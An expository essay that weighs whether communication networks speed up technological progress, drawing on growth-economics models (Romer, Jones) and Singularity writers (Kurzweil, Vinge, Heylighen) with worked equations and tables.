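# Whether Networked Communication Accelerates Technological Progress: Growth Economics and the Singularity Debate

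## What it would mean for communication to accelerate progress

Technological progress is the growth of a society's useful knowledge, such as how to make new products, make old ones more cheaply, and organise work better. People pass this knowledge on through communication networks, which have become faster and cheaper in steps, from the printing press through cheap post and the telegraph to the Internet. Recently, AI systems have also begun to exchange results with one another. Economists and economic historians have long asked how much such networks contribute to progress. The question also matters to the debate about the Singularity, a predicted period of technological change too fast for unaided humans to follow. Most writers tie the Singularity to greater-than-human intelligence.

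For forecasters, the question is whether communication independently causes progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, based his projection on computing power, accumulated knowledge and spending. He charted the growth of communications but gave them no variable in the model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) works from research effort instead. It calculates that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to double roughly every year for ten years. If networks separately change how much a given amount of computing or research yields, both kinds of projection omit a factor and could be wrong in either direction. Better networks might push progress ahead of the forecast. Or unrepeatable gains in communication may account for some of the past trend's steepness, in which case extrapolating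 the trend would overestimate future progress.

In the Overcoming Bias post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson attributes the four great jumps in the rate of innovation (natural selection, human culture, farming and industry) to better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them. Each of the last three multiplied the growth rate by about 60 or more. He is least certain about the cause of the industrial jump, and bets on the rise of science as a long-distance network of experts. But he adds that writing and electronic communication did not seem to change the growth rate when they arrived. He suspects that they were enabling factors, insufficient by themselves.

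### Ideas and nonrivalry

Growth economists treat all useful knowledge as a single quantity, the stock of ideas, written A. An idea in this sense is a design or a set of instructions for turning existing things into something more useful. Charles Jones (2019) gives calculus and the recipe for an antibiotic as examples in *Paul Romer*, a review of the Nobel laureate's work. Everything else is an object, such as a machine, a barrel of oil, or an hour of a doctor's time.

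Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up, whereas objects are rival because one person's use of a machine keeps others off it. Romer's favourite illustration was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Every child needs a new dose, but nobody has to discover the recipe again.

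A firm can double its output by building a second factory identical to the first and running it from the same blueprints. Doubling the objects is enough to double production, so a firm that also improves the blueprints will more than double it. Jones (2021) makes the same point about office work in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet has to be written only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per head.

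Nonrivalry means that any number of people can use an idea at once, but it doesn't ensure that they will. As Jones notes, patents can restrict the use of an idea, and people can forget one altogether, as happened with Roman concrete. A technique that only one workshop knows is in principle part of the stock of ideas, but it does little for anyone else's output or research. Communication can narrow this gap between what somebody knows and what a typical researcher can find and use.

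### Level effects, growth effects and acceleration

The claim that networks speed up progress can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. If nothing changes, an index of technology that starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year reaches 269 after 50 years.

Suppose a new network gives firms access to existing techniques they had lacked. The index jumps by 10% and then goes back to growing at 2%. After 50 years it stands at 296, still 10% above where it would have been. This is a level effect, meaning that technology stays permanently higher but its growth rate returns to the old value.

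Now suppose the network makes research permanently more productive and has a growth effect, meaning that growth rises from 2% to 3% for good. After 50 years the index stands at 438, 63% above the undisturbed path, and the gap keeps widening.

Only the third case is acceleration, because the growth rate itself keeps rising, from 2% in the first decade to 3% in the second, 4% in the third, and so on.

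| Years elapsed | Undisturbed, 2% | (a) 10% jump, then 2% | (b) 3% for good | (c) 2%, then 3%, then 4%, and so on by decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 | 122 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 | 164 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 | 707 |

The middle rows of the table show why people confuse the three. After ten years, the index has reached the same level under the one-off jump and permanently faster growth. After twenty, the jump and the acceleration are within a point of each other. A historian with only one later reading of the index could not tell which had occurred.

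Real level effects are even harder to recognise because they seldom arrive overnight. In *On the mechanics of economic development*, the economist Robert Lucas (1988) warned that even sophisticated discussions confuse the two kinds of effect. His example was the removal of trade barriers, which other economists had credited with several spurts of growth in poor countries. In the standard model of the time, removing an inefficiency can only shift the level of output. Lucas calculated that a gain of 5%, which he considered enormous, looks like half a percentage point of extra growth a year if it takes ten years to come through. If the 10% jump in case (a) were spread over ten years, the index would grow at just under 3% for that decade, practically the same as in case (b). A decade or two of faster growth after a new network arrives is therefore weak evidence that the network permanently raised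 the growth rate.

Acceleration is also confused with ordinary exponential growth. At a steady 2%, the index gains 2 points in its first year and more than 5 in its fiftieth, and many people would call that speeding up. Kurzweil uses "accelerating" for plain exponential growth as well as for the faster kind. But the growth rate is constant, and an economy can grow this way for centuries without anything resembling a Singularity. A modest growth effect would not produce one either. At 3%, the index doubles every 23 years instead of every 35, which is still a pace people can follow. Runaway change would require either a growth rate that keeps rising or a single increase on the scale of Hanson's historical jumps.

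### How communication could help and how it could hurt

The most obvious benefit is access to earlier results. Researchers build on these, and must do without or rediscover any they cannot find. In *Responding to reader questions*, Matt Clancy writes that the Internet has given more people access to frontier ideas and has probably been good for the overall rate of innovation, though he thinks its contribution to economic growth is not particularly large. The possible gain from access is also limited. If a typical researcher can find and use a fifth of existing knowledge, better networks could at most multiply that share by five.

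Networks also let people work together who would otherwise never have met. *The Internet and Access to Distant Ideas*, another of Clancy's posts, reports that the average distance between the inventors named on a patent tripled between 1975 and 2015. The pattern also holds for patents with exactly two inventors, so larger teams do not explain it. Clancy guesses that the Internet caused the increase. That is plausible for the later years, but the period begins long before most inventors were online, and cheaper flights and telephone calls may explain part of the increase.

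Then there is wasted effort. Two laboratories that know nothing of each other may spend years on the same problem, and for this reason Jones allows in his model for the possibility that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of innovation. News of what others are doing can spare some of that duplication. (Some of it is worth keeping, since a second laboratory that gets the same answer has checked the first.)

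Finally, networks can speed up adoption, the spread of a finished invention among its users. The economist Kevin Bryan stresses in a lecture that an invention creates value only when people use it, and he separates the diffusion of technology, in which new users take up a product, from the diffusion of knowledge. The two need different amounts of communication. In the Overcoming Bias post *A History Of Foom*, Hanson observes that domesticated seeds and machines embody an innovation, so a buyer can benefit without learning how it was developed. Faster adoption of existing inventions is a level effect almost by definition, because it brings production closer to the best known methods without improving them. But in Bryan's account, users' experience also leads to changes in the invention itself, so faster adoption might have more than a level effect.

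More communication could also slow progress. Researchers have limited time to read, so when the volume of results doubles, each can take in a smaller share of them and spends longer choosing which to read. Communication could also encourage conformity. If everyone can immediately see which method currently works best, fewer people will persist with an alternative that looks worse today but might have proved better in ten years. Visible success can also draw researchers to the same few fashionable topics, where they duplicate each other's work, a problem that good communication was supposed to remove.

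Simple simulations show that either of these forces can outweigh the other. *Technological progress and innovation cascades in Watts-Strogatz networks* (2026) describes a model in which an agent copies a neighbour's technology when the advantage exceeds a set cost. Progress is fastest when that cost is intermediate. By contrast, *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) simulates linked technologies and finds that slow invention with rapid diffusion sustains growth for longer, and to a higher level, than rapid invention with slow diffusion. Neither result measures an actual economy, but they make it unsafe to assume that every improvement in connection speeds progress.

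The shape of a network matters as well as its size. Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, in Our World in Data's *The importance of social networks for innovation and productivity* (2019), notes that people tend to associate with others like themselves. The stronger this tendency, the more easily an idea takes hold within one group, though it sometimes spreads more slowly and less widely through the whole population.

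### What researchers measure and how they compare

Nobody can count ideas directly, so researchers use substitutes. The most common is the patent, a government grant that gives an inventor property rights in a new invention. Patents record dates, places and names, so they are convenient for tracing the effect of a new postal route or telegraph line. But they leave out inventions that firms keep secret and improvements that nobody would think of patenting. A patent count can easily miss know-how such as Ortiz-Ospina's opening example, which lets Southwest Airlines prepare an aircraft for its next flight in half the time it took in the 1970s. A simple count also gives a trivial gadget the same weight as the transistor, and it can rise just because patenting has become cheaper.

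An applicant for a patent must list the earlier patents on which the invention builds. These citations, like the references in scientific papers, form what Our World in Data calls a "paper trail" of ideas. They are a closer measure of communication than patent counts. But an inventor may learn a great deal from a conversation without citing anything, or may cite a patent that only a lawyer or an examiner has read. Nearby inventors may also cite each other often because firms in one industry cluster together, whether or not their engineers talk.

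Total factor productivity, the usual proxy for the technology of a whole economy, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth by subtraction. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour earns three quarters of national income. Labour and capital then each account for 0.75 points of growth, which leaves 1.5 points for productivity. Jones uses this remainder as an estimate of growth in the stock of ideas, but it also includes everything else that the subtraction missed. For example, productivity rises when workers move to jobs that suit them better, even if nobody has had a new idea. A useful service that people get for free, on the other hand, may hardly register.

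Whether technological progress appears to be accelerating can depend on whether it is measured by patents or by productivity. In a reader's comment on Kurzweil at Econlib (2005), the economist Barkley Rosser remarked that patents had been issued at an accelerating rate for decades, while productivity growth had changed little from one decade to the next. He considered these trends compatible because each additional piece of research may yield less.

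Even a perfect measure of progress would not show whether communication caused it. Prosperous, inventive towns attract telegraph lines and fast Internet connections, so simply comparing connected and unconnected towns proves little. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are historical changes that affected some places or people more than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied. They usually analyse these changes with a method called difference-in-differences.

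Suppose a reform cuts the price of letters to remote towns but not to towns near the capital. After the reform, average patents per year rise from 10 to 16 in the remote towns and from 12 to 15 in the near ones. Comparing the remote towns before and after the reform gives a gain of 6, but patenting was rising everywhere. Comparing the two groups after the reform gives a difference of only 1, because the remote towns started 2 behind. Difference-in-differences subtracts the near towns' gain of 3 from the remote towns' gain of 6 and attributes the remaining 3 to cheaper letters.

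The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by the same amount in the years before it. Two other difficulties are particular to communication. Inventors may move to the towns that gain, which makes the reform look better than it was for the country as a whole. People near the capital also receive letters from the remote towns and may invent more because of them, which shrinks the measured difference. This second difficulty matters most for the question of growth effects, because the subtraction removes any increase in invention that all towns share. If the reform had also given every town two more patents a year, the answer would still have been 3.

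## How Kurzweil and Vinge treat communication

Kurzweil and Vinge, who made the Singularity widely known, reasoned from long trends and from what intelligent machines would be able to do. They did not try to isolate the effect of communication the way researchers do with natural experiments. Communication is prominent in their accounts, but they differ over whether it drives progress or results from it.

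### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil presents his law of accelerating returns as a property of every evolutionary process, from the first cells to computer chips. Each stage produces better methods for creating the next, so the pace of progress rises exponentially. Engineers, for example, design new computers with software that runs on the old ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

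In Kurzweil's account, each method, or "paradigm", improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. Progress continues because another paradigm takes over. By 2001 he had counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of them.

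Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A rate that doubles every decade grows at a steady 7% a year, so this estimate doesn't require the growth rate itself to rise. Over a century, such growth adds up to roughly 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate, or about 20,000 if each decade is counted at its final rate. Kurzweil bases his case for faster-than-exponential growth on his model of computing.

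### Computing power, knowledge and spending

The model begins with two quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is "world knowledge", by which Kurzweil means knowledge of how to design and build computers. W is therefore narrower than the stock of ideas A. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

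V = C1·W and dW/dt = C2·V

Here C1 and C2 are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, and the solution is

W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t)

where W0 is the knowledge available at the start. Knowledge grows at the constant rate C1·C2, and computing power grows with it. If C1·C2 is 0.1 per year, both grow by about 10% a year indefinitely. Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because independent improvements multiply each other's effects. A chip that runs twice as fast, with an algorithm that needs half as many steps, does four times as much.

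But steady exponential growth did not fit his data. By his count, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He therefore added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate g, so that N = N0·e^(gt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing, N·V:

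dW/dt = C2·N·V = C1·C2·N0·e^(gt)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is C1·C2·N0·e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time t gives

W = W0·exp[(C1·C2·N0/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential. It becomes enormous but stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil accepts that. Kurzweil (2006) explained in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that his metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outsider has difficulty seeing, not to a point of infinity.

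The 2001 essay gives a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, this reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of t squared, whose growth rate rises linearly. If the rate were 10% after twenty years, it would be 20% after forty, 30% after sixty and 40% after eighty. If a double exponential's growth rate also rose from 10% to 20% between years twenty and forty, it would reach 40% after sixty years and 80% after eighty. The error is only in the algebra, since the essay's assumptions do imply a double exponential. Kurzweil (2005) gave a solution of the right form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his later book.

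The curve that he fitted to twentieth-century machines is also a double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve the doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Critics dispute Kurzweil's trend data, but even if the curve is right, it does not show why growth accelerated. In the model, all of the acceleration comes from growth in spending (N). If spending stopped growing, knowledge would go back to growing at a constant rate. Kurzweil does not derive the growth of spending from anything else in the equations, but supports it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with the history of the computer industry, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of revenue. This explanation is reasonable, but anything else that made computer designers steadily more productive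 over the same century, such as better contact with one another, could have bent the curve in the same way.

### Where communication appears in Kurzweil's account

Kurzweil describes the growth of communications technology as even more explosive than that of computing and no less significant. He cites rising curves as evidence. The number of computers attached to the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s, without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. He wrote that the power of wireless communication was doubling every ten or eleven months.

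Kurzweil uses these curves to show that the law holds outside computing, not to ask whether invention in other fields would have been slower without the Internet. He attributes the Singularity to the interplay of many technologies, which allows for such an effect. In the same essay he complains that economic policy relies on models that do not adequately represent bandwidth, though his own model also omits it.

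In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil also treats older communication networks as a sign that progress is speeding up. He plots the time between milestones in biological and technological history, including printing, the telephone and the World Wide Web, and the gaps get shorter toward the present. He counts printing as a milestone in the same way as the wheel, even though printing spreads ideas.

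He gives communication a larger part when he turns to intelligent machines. In an essay for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, points out that he cannot download his knowledge of French into another person, whereas one machine can pass what it has learned to another. His example from practice was speech recognition. Researchers spent years training one computer to recognise continuous speech, after which anyone could load the trained patterns onto a personal computer in seconds. The 2005 book lists many advantages of machine intelligence, and he introduces this one with the words "perhaps most important". He also expects machines to reach all of civilisation's knowledge through the Internet, and to merge into one and separate again at will. (How much present AI systems gain from exchanging results is an empirical matter.)

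Yet instant copying between machines cannot raise growth in his model, because the model already assumes perfect sharing. W is a single pool of knowledge open to everyone, and each new piece adds to computing power in full as soon as it exists, wherever it exists. In the equations, an engineer in 1910 already draws on everything that rivals abroad have discovered, including what they keep secret.

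Elsewhere in the book, by contrast, Kurzweil writes that the brain works so slowly that its bandwidth for new information is extremely limited compared with the exponential growth of human knowledge. If that is right, the fraction of W that one person can use shrinks as W grows, and a model of human engineers needs to represent that decline.

The appendix does contain one term for communication. There Kurzweil derives the double exponential a second time, without spending, from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network of n users is worth an amount proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because if the Internet doubled in size it would become more valuable to him but not twice as valuable. He put the value to each user at log n, and the value of the whole network at n·log n. Using W in place of n, he obtained

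dW/dt = W + W·ln W

If L stands for ln W, this equation becomes dL/dt = 1 + L. L therefore grows exponentially, and W grows double exponentially. (The solution he prints, W = exp(e^t), belongs to the equation without the first W. For a start at W = 1, the right one is exp(e^t − 1), which has the same general shape.)

The forecast depends heavily on the rule used for the value of a network, as the last two rows of this table show. Substituting Metcalfe's rule would produce hyperbolic growth.

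| What adds to knowledge | Equation, with constants left out | Growth rate of W |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | dW/dt = W | Constant |
| Computing power and exponentially growing spending | dW/dt = e^t·W | Grows exponentially, always finite |
| Existing knowledge and a network worth n·log n | dW/dt = W + W·ln W | Grows exponentially, always finite |
| Existing knowledge and a network worth n² | dW/dt = W + W² | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

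Kurzweil chose the logarithm partly for reasons from outside the study of networks. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and the trends already matched a double exponential. The match with the data is therefore not independent evidence for the network effect, especially as growing spending explains the same curve. Putting W in place of n also makes the network a function of knowledge, so the equation cannot distinguish between two societies that have the same knowledge but differ in how freely people publish. Finding out what communication contributes would require that comparison.

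The network term also does not seem to have influenced the predicted date. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by the forecasting project AI Impacts, traces the year 2045 largely to hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. It starts from the price of computing in the early 2030s and the world's annual spending on it. Kurzweil's later publications keep to the same approach. He included the mathematics of the law again as a supplement in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, and his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the date of 2045.

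### Adding an access share to the model

A small change to the first model shows what perfect sharing leaves out. It is an illustration, not part of Kurzweil's work. Let κ, the access share, be the fraction of existing knowledge that a typical computer designer can find and use. Computing power then depends only on the accessible part of W:

V = C1·κ·W, so dW/dt = C1·C2·κ·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now C1·C2·κ, where κ is the access share. Suppose C1·C2 is 10% a year. If κ is 0.2, knowledge grows by 2% a year. If a new network raises κ to 0.4, growth doubles to 4%. Further improvements in communication could raise growth to at most 10%, when κ is 1 and everyone can use all knowledge.

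In this model, a better network has a level effect as well as a growth effect. When κ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, computing power doubles at once because designers start using techniques that others already had. Growth accelerates only while κ keeps rising.

The ceiling on κ affects what Kurzweil's trend implies about future growth. On his fitted curve, the growth rate of computing power was 3.4 times as high in 2000 as in 1900. Rising spending could have caused that, but with constant spending, an access share that rose smoothly from 0.25 to 0.85 over the century would have produced almost the same curve. If spending was responsible and keeps growing as before, the doubling time falls from 1.2 years in 2000 to about eight months in 2050. If access was responsible, κ can rise by only another 0.15, and the doubling time never falls much below a year. Nobody has measured κ over the century, but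 spending on computers certainly grew, so access is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. Forecasters should not extrapolate whatever part did come from access.

The growth effect also depends on Kurzweil's assumption that knowledge accumulates in strict proportion to computing power. If improvements become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the same increase in κ raises growth only temporarily.

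### Vinge's networks

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave communication a more active role. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he defined the Singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity; people and computers might become so closely connected that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain.

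Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, which he thought was probably a much easier route than pure AI because it builds on human minds that already work. He considered every improvement in people's ability to find and communicate information to be, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His recommended projects included local networks that would make a team more effective than its individual members, partly by separating their expertise from their egos.

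Vinge had the highest hopes for the Internet, which he thought was advancing faster than any other project on his list and might lead to the Singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of public discussion groups where system administrators helped one another. He thought the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without that help. This is a case of a rising access share, because once one administrator had solved a problem, thousands of others did not have to solve it again.

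The example shows that a network can make its users more capable, but not that it can wake up as a superhuman intelligence. Vinge gave no measure of how much connection a superhuman network would need, and no equation linking connection to the rate of progress. His broad definition makes that link harder to establish. If every gain in access is a gain in intelligence, then writing and the telegraph amplified intelligence too, yet Hanson saw no change in the growth rate when writing and electronic communication arrived. Vinge did not think faster ordinary progress would be enough for a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

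Vinge also considered the faster spread of ideas a symptom of the approaching Singularity. When he began writing, he could easily think of ideas that would take decades to enter the general culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

If he was right and the delay fell from twenty years to eighteen months, each idea would reach the public eighteen and a half years earlier. While the delay was shrinking, more ideas would reach the public each year than people were thinking up, and the world would seem to be speeding up. Once the delay stopped shrinking, ideas would arrive only as fast as people had them. A delay, like the access share, has a limit because it cannot fall below zero, so faster spread alone is a level effect.

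Twelve years later, Vinge's (2005) conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still listed an Internet that becomes alive and intelligent among the possible paths to the Singularity. He added that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, which technology can draw on bit by bit. But he also offered a half-joking law under which the Singularity would fail to happen. Under this law, software's maximum effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory. Each doubling of bandwidth would then add the same amount, so a network whose capacity doubled every year would improve its users' software only linearly. He named failing software projects and demand for hardware that lagged behind Moore's law as symptoms to watch for.

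So far, AI systems have come closer to the superhuman intelligence Vinge described than any network has on its own. But developers trained many of these systems on text that people had put on the Internet, so AI and networks were never entirely separate paths to it.

### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, goes further than Kurzweil or Vinge and treats falling friction in communication as one cause of progress. He describes the people and machines on the Internet as an emerging "global brain". In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he defines it as a system that makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas, and that no individual, organisation or machine controls.

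In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen argues that competition keeps raising efficiency, because firms, institutions and technologies that achieve more with less tend to displace the others. He thinks of this as a reduction of friction, the loss between a cause and its effects. For example, a story passed on by word of mouth soon loses most of its detail and picks up errors, but an e-mail arrives intact however many people forward it.

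Lower friction makes it easier for people to generate, test and communicate new ideas, and leaves them more time and energy for research. They also collaborate without planning to, through what Heylighen calls stigmergy, in which one person changes a shared environment, such as a website, and the change prompts someone else to add to it. The resulting innovations lower friction further. Heylighen extrapolates this feedback as hyperbolic growth, with a singularity around 2040.

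He illustrates the fall in friction with transmission speeds. A letter of 10,000 bytes that took a month by horse travelled at an average of 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, the first data links between computers carried 300 in the 1960s, and a basic modem carried some 60,000 in the 2000s. The best fibre-optic cables carried billions. Over two centuries, transmission speed rose about 100 billion times, doubling every five and a half years on average.

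No measure of living standards or productivity has risen on anything like that scale, and none should be expected to, because faster communication directly shortens only the time spent waiting for information. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 20 spent waiting for information from elsewhere and 80 spent on thinking and experiments. If messages become ten times faster, the project takes 82 days. If they become 100 billion times faster, it takes 80. The first tenfold improvement saves 18 days, and all further improvements save at most two more. A larger gain would have to come from shortening the other 80 days, for instance if researchers dropped experiments that someone else had already done.

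The date of 2040 allows a sharper test, because in hyperbolic growth of the usual kind the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining before the singularity. There were 75 years remaining in 1965 and 35 in 2005, so the growth rate of technology should have more than doubled between those years. By 2026, with 14 years remaining, it should have grown to two and a half times its 2005 level. Rosser's remark in 2005 that productivity growth had changed little from one decade to the next counts against the first prediction. Heylighen's warning that numbers capture his trends only partially and that the speed of progress has its ups and downs offers some defence, as does the fact that productivity statistics miss many free services. But a temporary dip is a poor explanation for a growth rate that fails to double in forty years.

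Heylighen has also described how falling friction can create new obstacles. His draft paper *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (2002) argues that the same efficiency gains that remove physical constraints bring information overload and a loss of control. In *The Global Superorganism*, he expects the global brain to solve this problem, because a less stable society needs more capacity to process information, and an intelligent computer network would provide it. In his more recent lecture notes, *Technology & Society* (2021), he still presents accelerating evolution as leading to a global superorganism.

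If overload is the stronger effect, the access share can fall while transmission speeds rise. A researcher who has time for 200 papers a year can read a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000. If cheaper publishing raises the output to 4,000, the same researcher can read only a twentieth, however quickly the papers arrive. Better search might more than make up for this by picking out the 200 that matter, but bits per second do not measure improvements in selection.

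## Growth models with one shared stock of ideas

Better access to existing results speeds up progress either for a few decades or permanently, depending on how much new research builds on those results. Growth economists model this relationship with an equation called the idea production function. Like Kurzweil's W, its stock of ideas is shared by all researchers. The equation has no separate term for communication, but communication could enter it in several places, with very different consequences.

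### The idea production function

The usual form is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year. A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers, and δ is research efficiency, or how much a given number of researchers discover from a given stock.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the discoveries, because some of them find what others have already found.

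The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present ones. If φ is positive, a larger stock of ideas makes each researcher more productive, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes as standing on the shoulders of predecessors. With φ at 0.5, for example, quadrupling the stock doubles each researcher's yearly output of ideas. If φ is negative, a larger stock makes each researcher less productive. Jones compares this case to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where every catch makes the next one harder. With φ at −1, doubling the stock halves each researcher's yearly output.

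Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, a larger stock of ideas lowers the growth rate, even if it makes researchers more productive. If φ = 0.5, a stock four times as large yields twice as many new ideas a year, so the stock grows at half the rate.

Better communication most naturally raises δ. The access share κ affects only how much researchers benefit from others' discoveries, because those discoveries make new ideas harder to find whether or not a researcher hears of them. If the benefit is proportional to the knowledge a researcher can reach, doubling κ doubles δ. If the benefit grows less than proportionally, δ rises by less.

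### Romer's model: a lasting gain in growth

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, set both exponents to 1 and measured R by the researchers' human capital, meaning their education and training. In his model, each researcher's output of new designs is δ times their human capital times the portion of the stock of ideas they can access. Romer assumed that all researchers have free access to the whole stock, which amounts to setting κ to 1.

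He defended the assumption by appealing to nonrivalry and patent law. A patent on a widget stops other firms from making widgets, but a rival inventor can study the patent application and use what they learn to design a "wodget". His defense establishes that the rival is allowed to read the application, but not that the rival has heard of the widget.

With the access share put back, the growth rate in Romer's model is δκR, so doubling κ doubles growth permanently, as it did in Kurzweil's model. In Romer's full model, people also choose between research and manufacturing. Doubling κ then more than doubles growth, because higher research efficiency draws more people into research. The full model also has a threshold level of human capital below which research is unprofitable, so nobody does any and growth is zero. Since human capital and δ enter the growth formula only as a product, a better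 network could in principle move such an economy above the threshold.

Romer applied the model to economic integration by comparing two identical economies in isolation with the same two fully integrated from the start. He found that integration raises the growth rate, and his formula implies that the rate more than doubles. This comparison merges the economies' markets as well as their knowledge, so it does not isolate the effect of communication. As evidence, he cited the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who found that patenting rose sharply in American counties after a canal or a dredged river reached them. But waterways carried goods to new customers as well as news to inventors, so this evidence does not isolate communication either. A level effect would also produce a sharp rise in patenting at first.

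These results all depend on φ being exactly 1. Romer admitted that this makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result". He chose this value because it simplified the algebra and because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

Kurzweil's model has the same structure as Romer's, with spending on computation in place of researchers, and both accelerate in the same way when their inputs grow. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows that if a fixed fraction of a growing population does research, the growth rate of income per head itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil forecast this acceleration, but Jones took it as a reason to reject the equation.

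### Jones's model: a lasting gain in level

Research effort in the industrialised countries rose for decades without a matching rise in growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, therefore set φ below 1 in Romer's model. In this and other semi-endogenous models, sustained growth needs ever more research effort because ideas get harder to find.

The long-run growth rate follows from the formula δR^λ / A^(1−φ). It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

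long-run growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ)

The long-run growth rate does not depend on research efficiency, δ. A better network brings more discoveries at first, but these use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back to its old rate. The level of technology stays higher than it would otherwise have been, because A on the long-run path is proportional to δ^(1/(1−φ)). William Nordhaus derived the dependence of long-run growth on population growth in 1969 and, according to Jones's 2004 chapter, called it a "peculiar result".

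The formula applies to the world rather than to single countries. Jones remarks that nobody believes Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of its own researchers' ideas. Almost all countries eventually benefit from ideas created elsewhere, so n is the growth rate of the total number of researchers who contribute to the common pool. The model does not cover how long ideas take to spread between countries.

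### What a doubling of research efficiency does

Suppose that 1−φ is 3, roughly what Jones infers from American data, and that λn is 3% a year. Long-run growth is then 1% a year. Now suppose that a new network doubles δ overnight.

Let A be 1 at that moment. With φ at −2, the idea production function is dA/dt = δR^λ/A². Multiplying both sides by 3A² removes A from the right side, because 3A²·dA/dt is the yearly change in A³:

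d(A³)/dt = 3δR^λ

Without the new network, δR^λ would start at 0.01 and grow at 3% a year, so A³ would simply follow e^(0.03t). With δ doubled, δR^λ starts at 0.02 instead, and adding up the yearly changes gives

A³ = 1 + 2(e^(0.03t) − 1) = 2e^(0.03t) − 1

Dividing by the old path, e^(0.03t), shows how far ahead technology is at each date:

A / A without the network = (2 − e^(−0.03t))^(1/3)

The growth rate along the new path is

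growth rate = 1% / (1 − ½e^(−0.03t))

The growth rate of technology starts at 2%, falls to 1.5% after about 14 years, when e^(−0.03t) equals 2/3, and falls to 1.1% after about 57 years. The level of technology approaches the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, times what it would otherwise have been, a lead of about 26%.

| Years after δ doubles | Growth rate | Technology compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
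| 0 | 2.0% | The same |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| 100 | 1.03% | 25% higher |
| Long run | 1.0% | 26% higher |

At 1% growth, a lead of 26% is worth about 23 years of progress. The network has the same effect as doubling effective research effort, R^λ, which is growing at 3% a year and would have doubled anyway in about 23 years.

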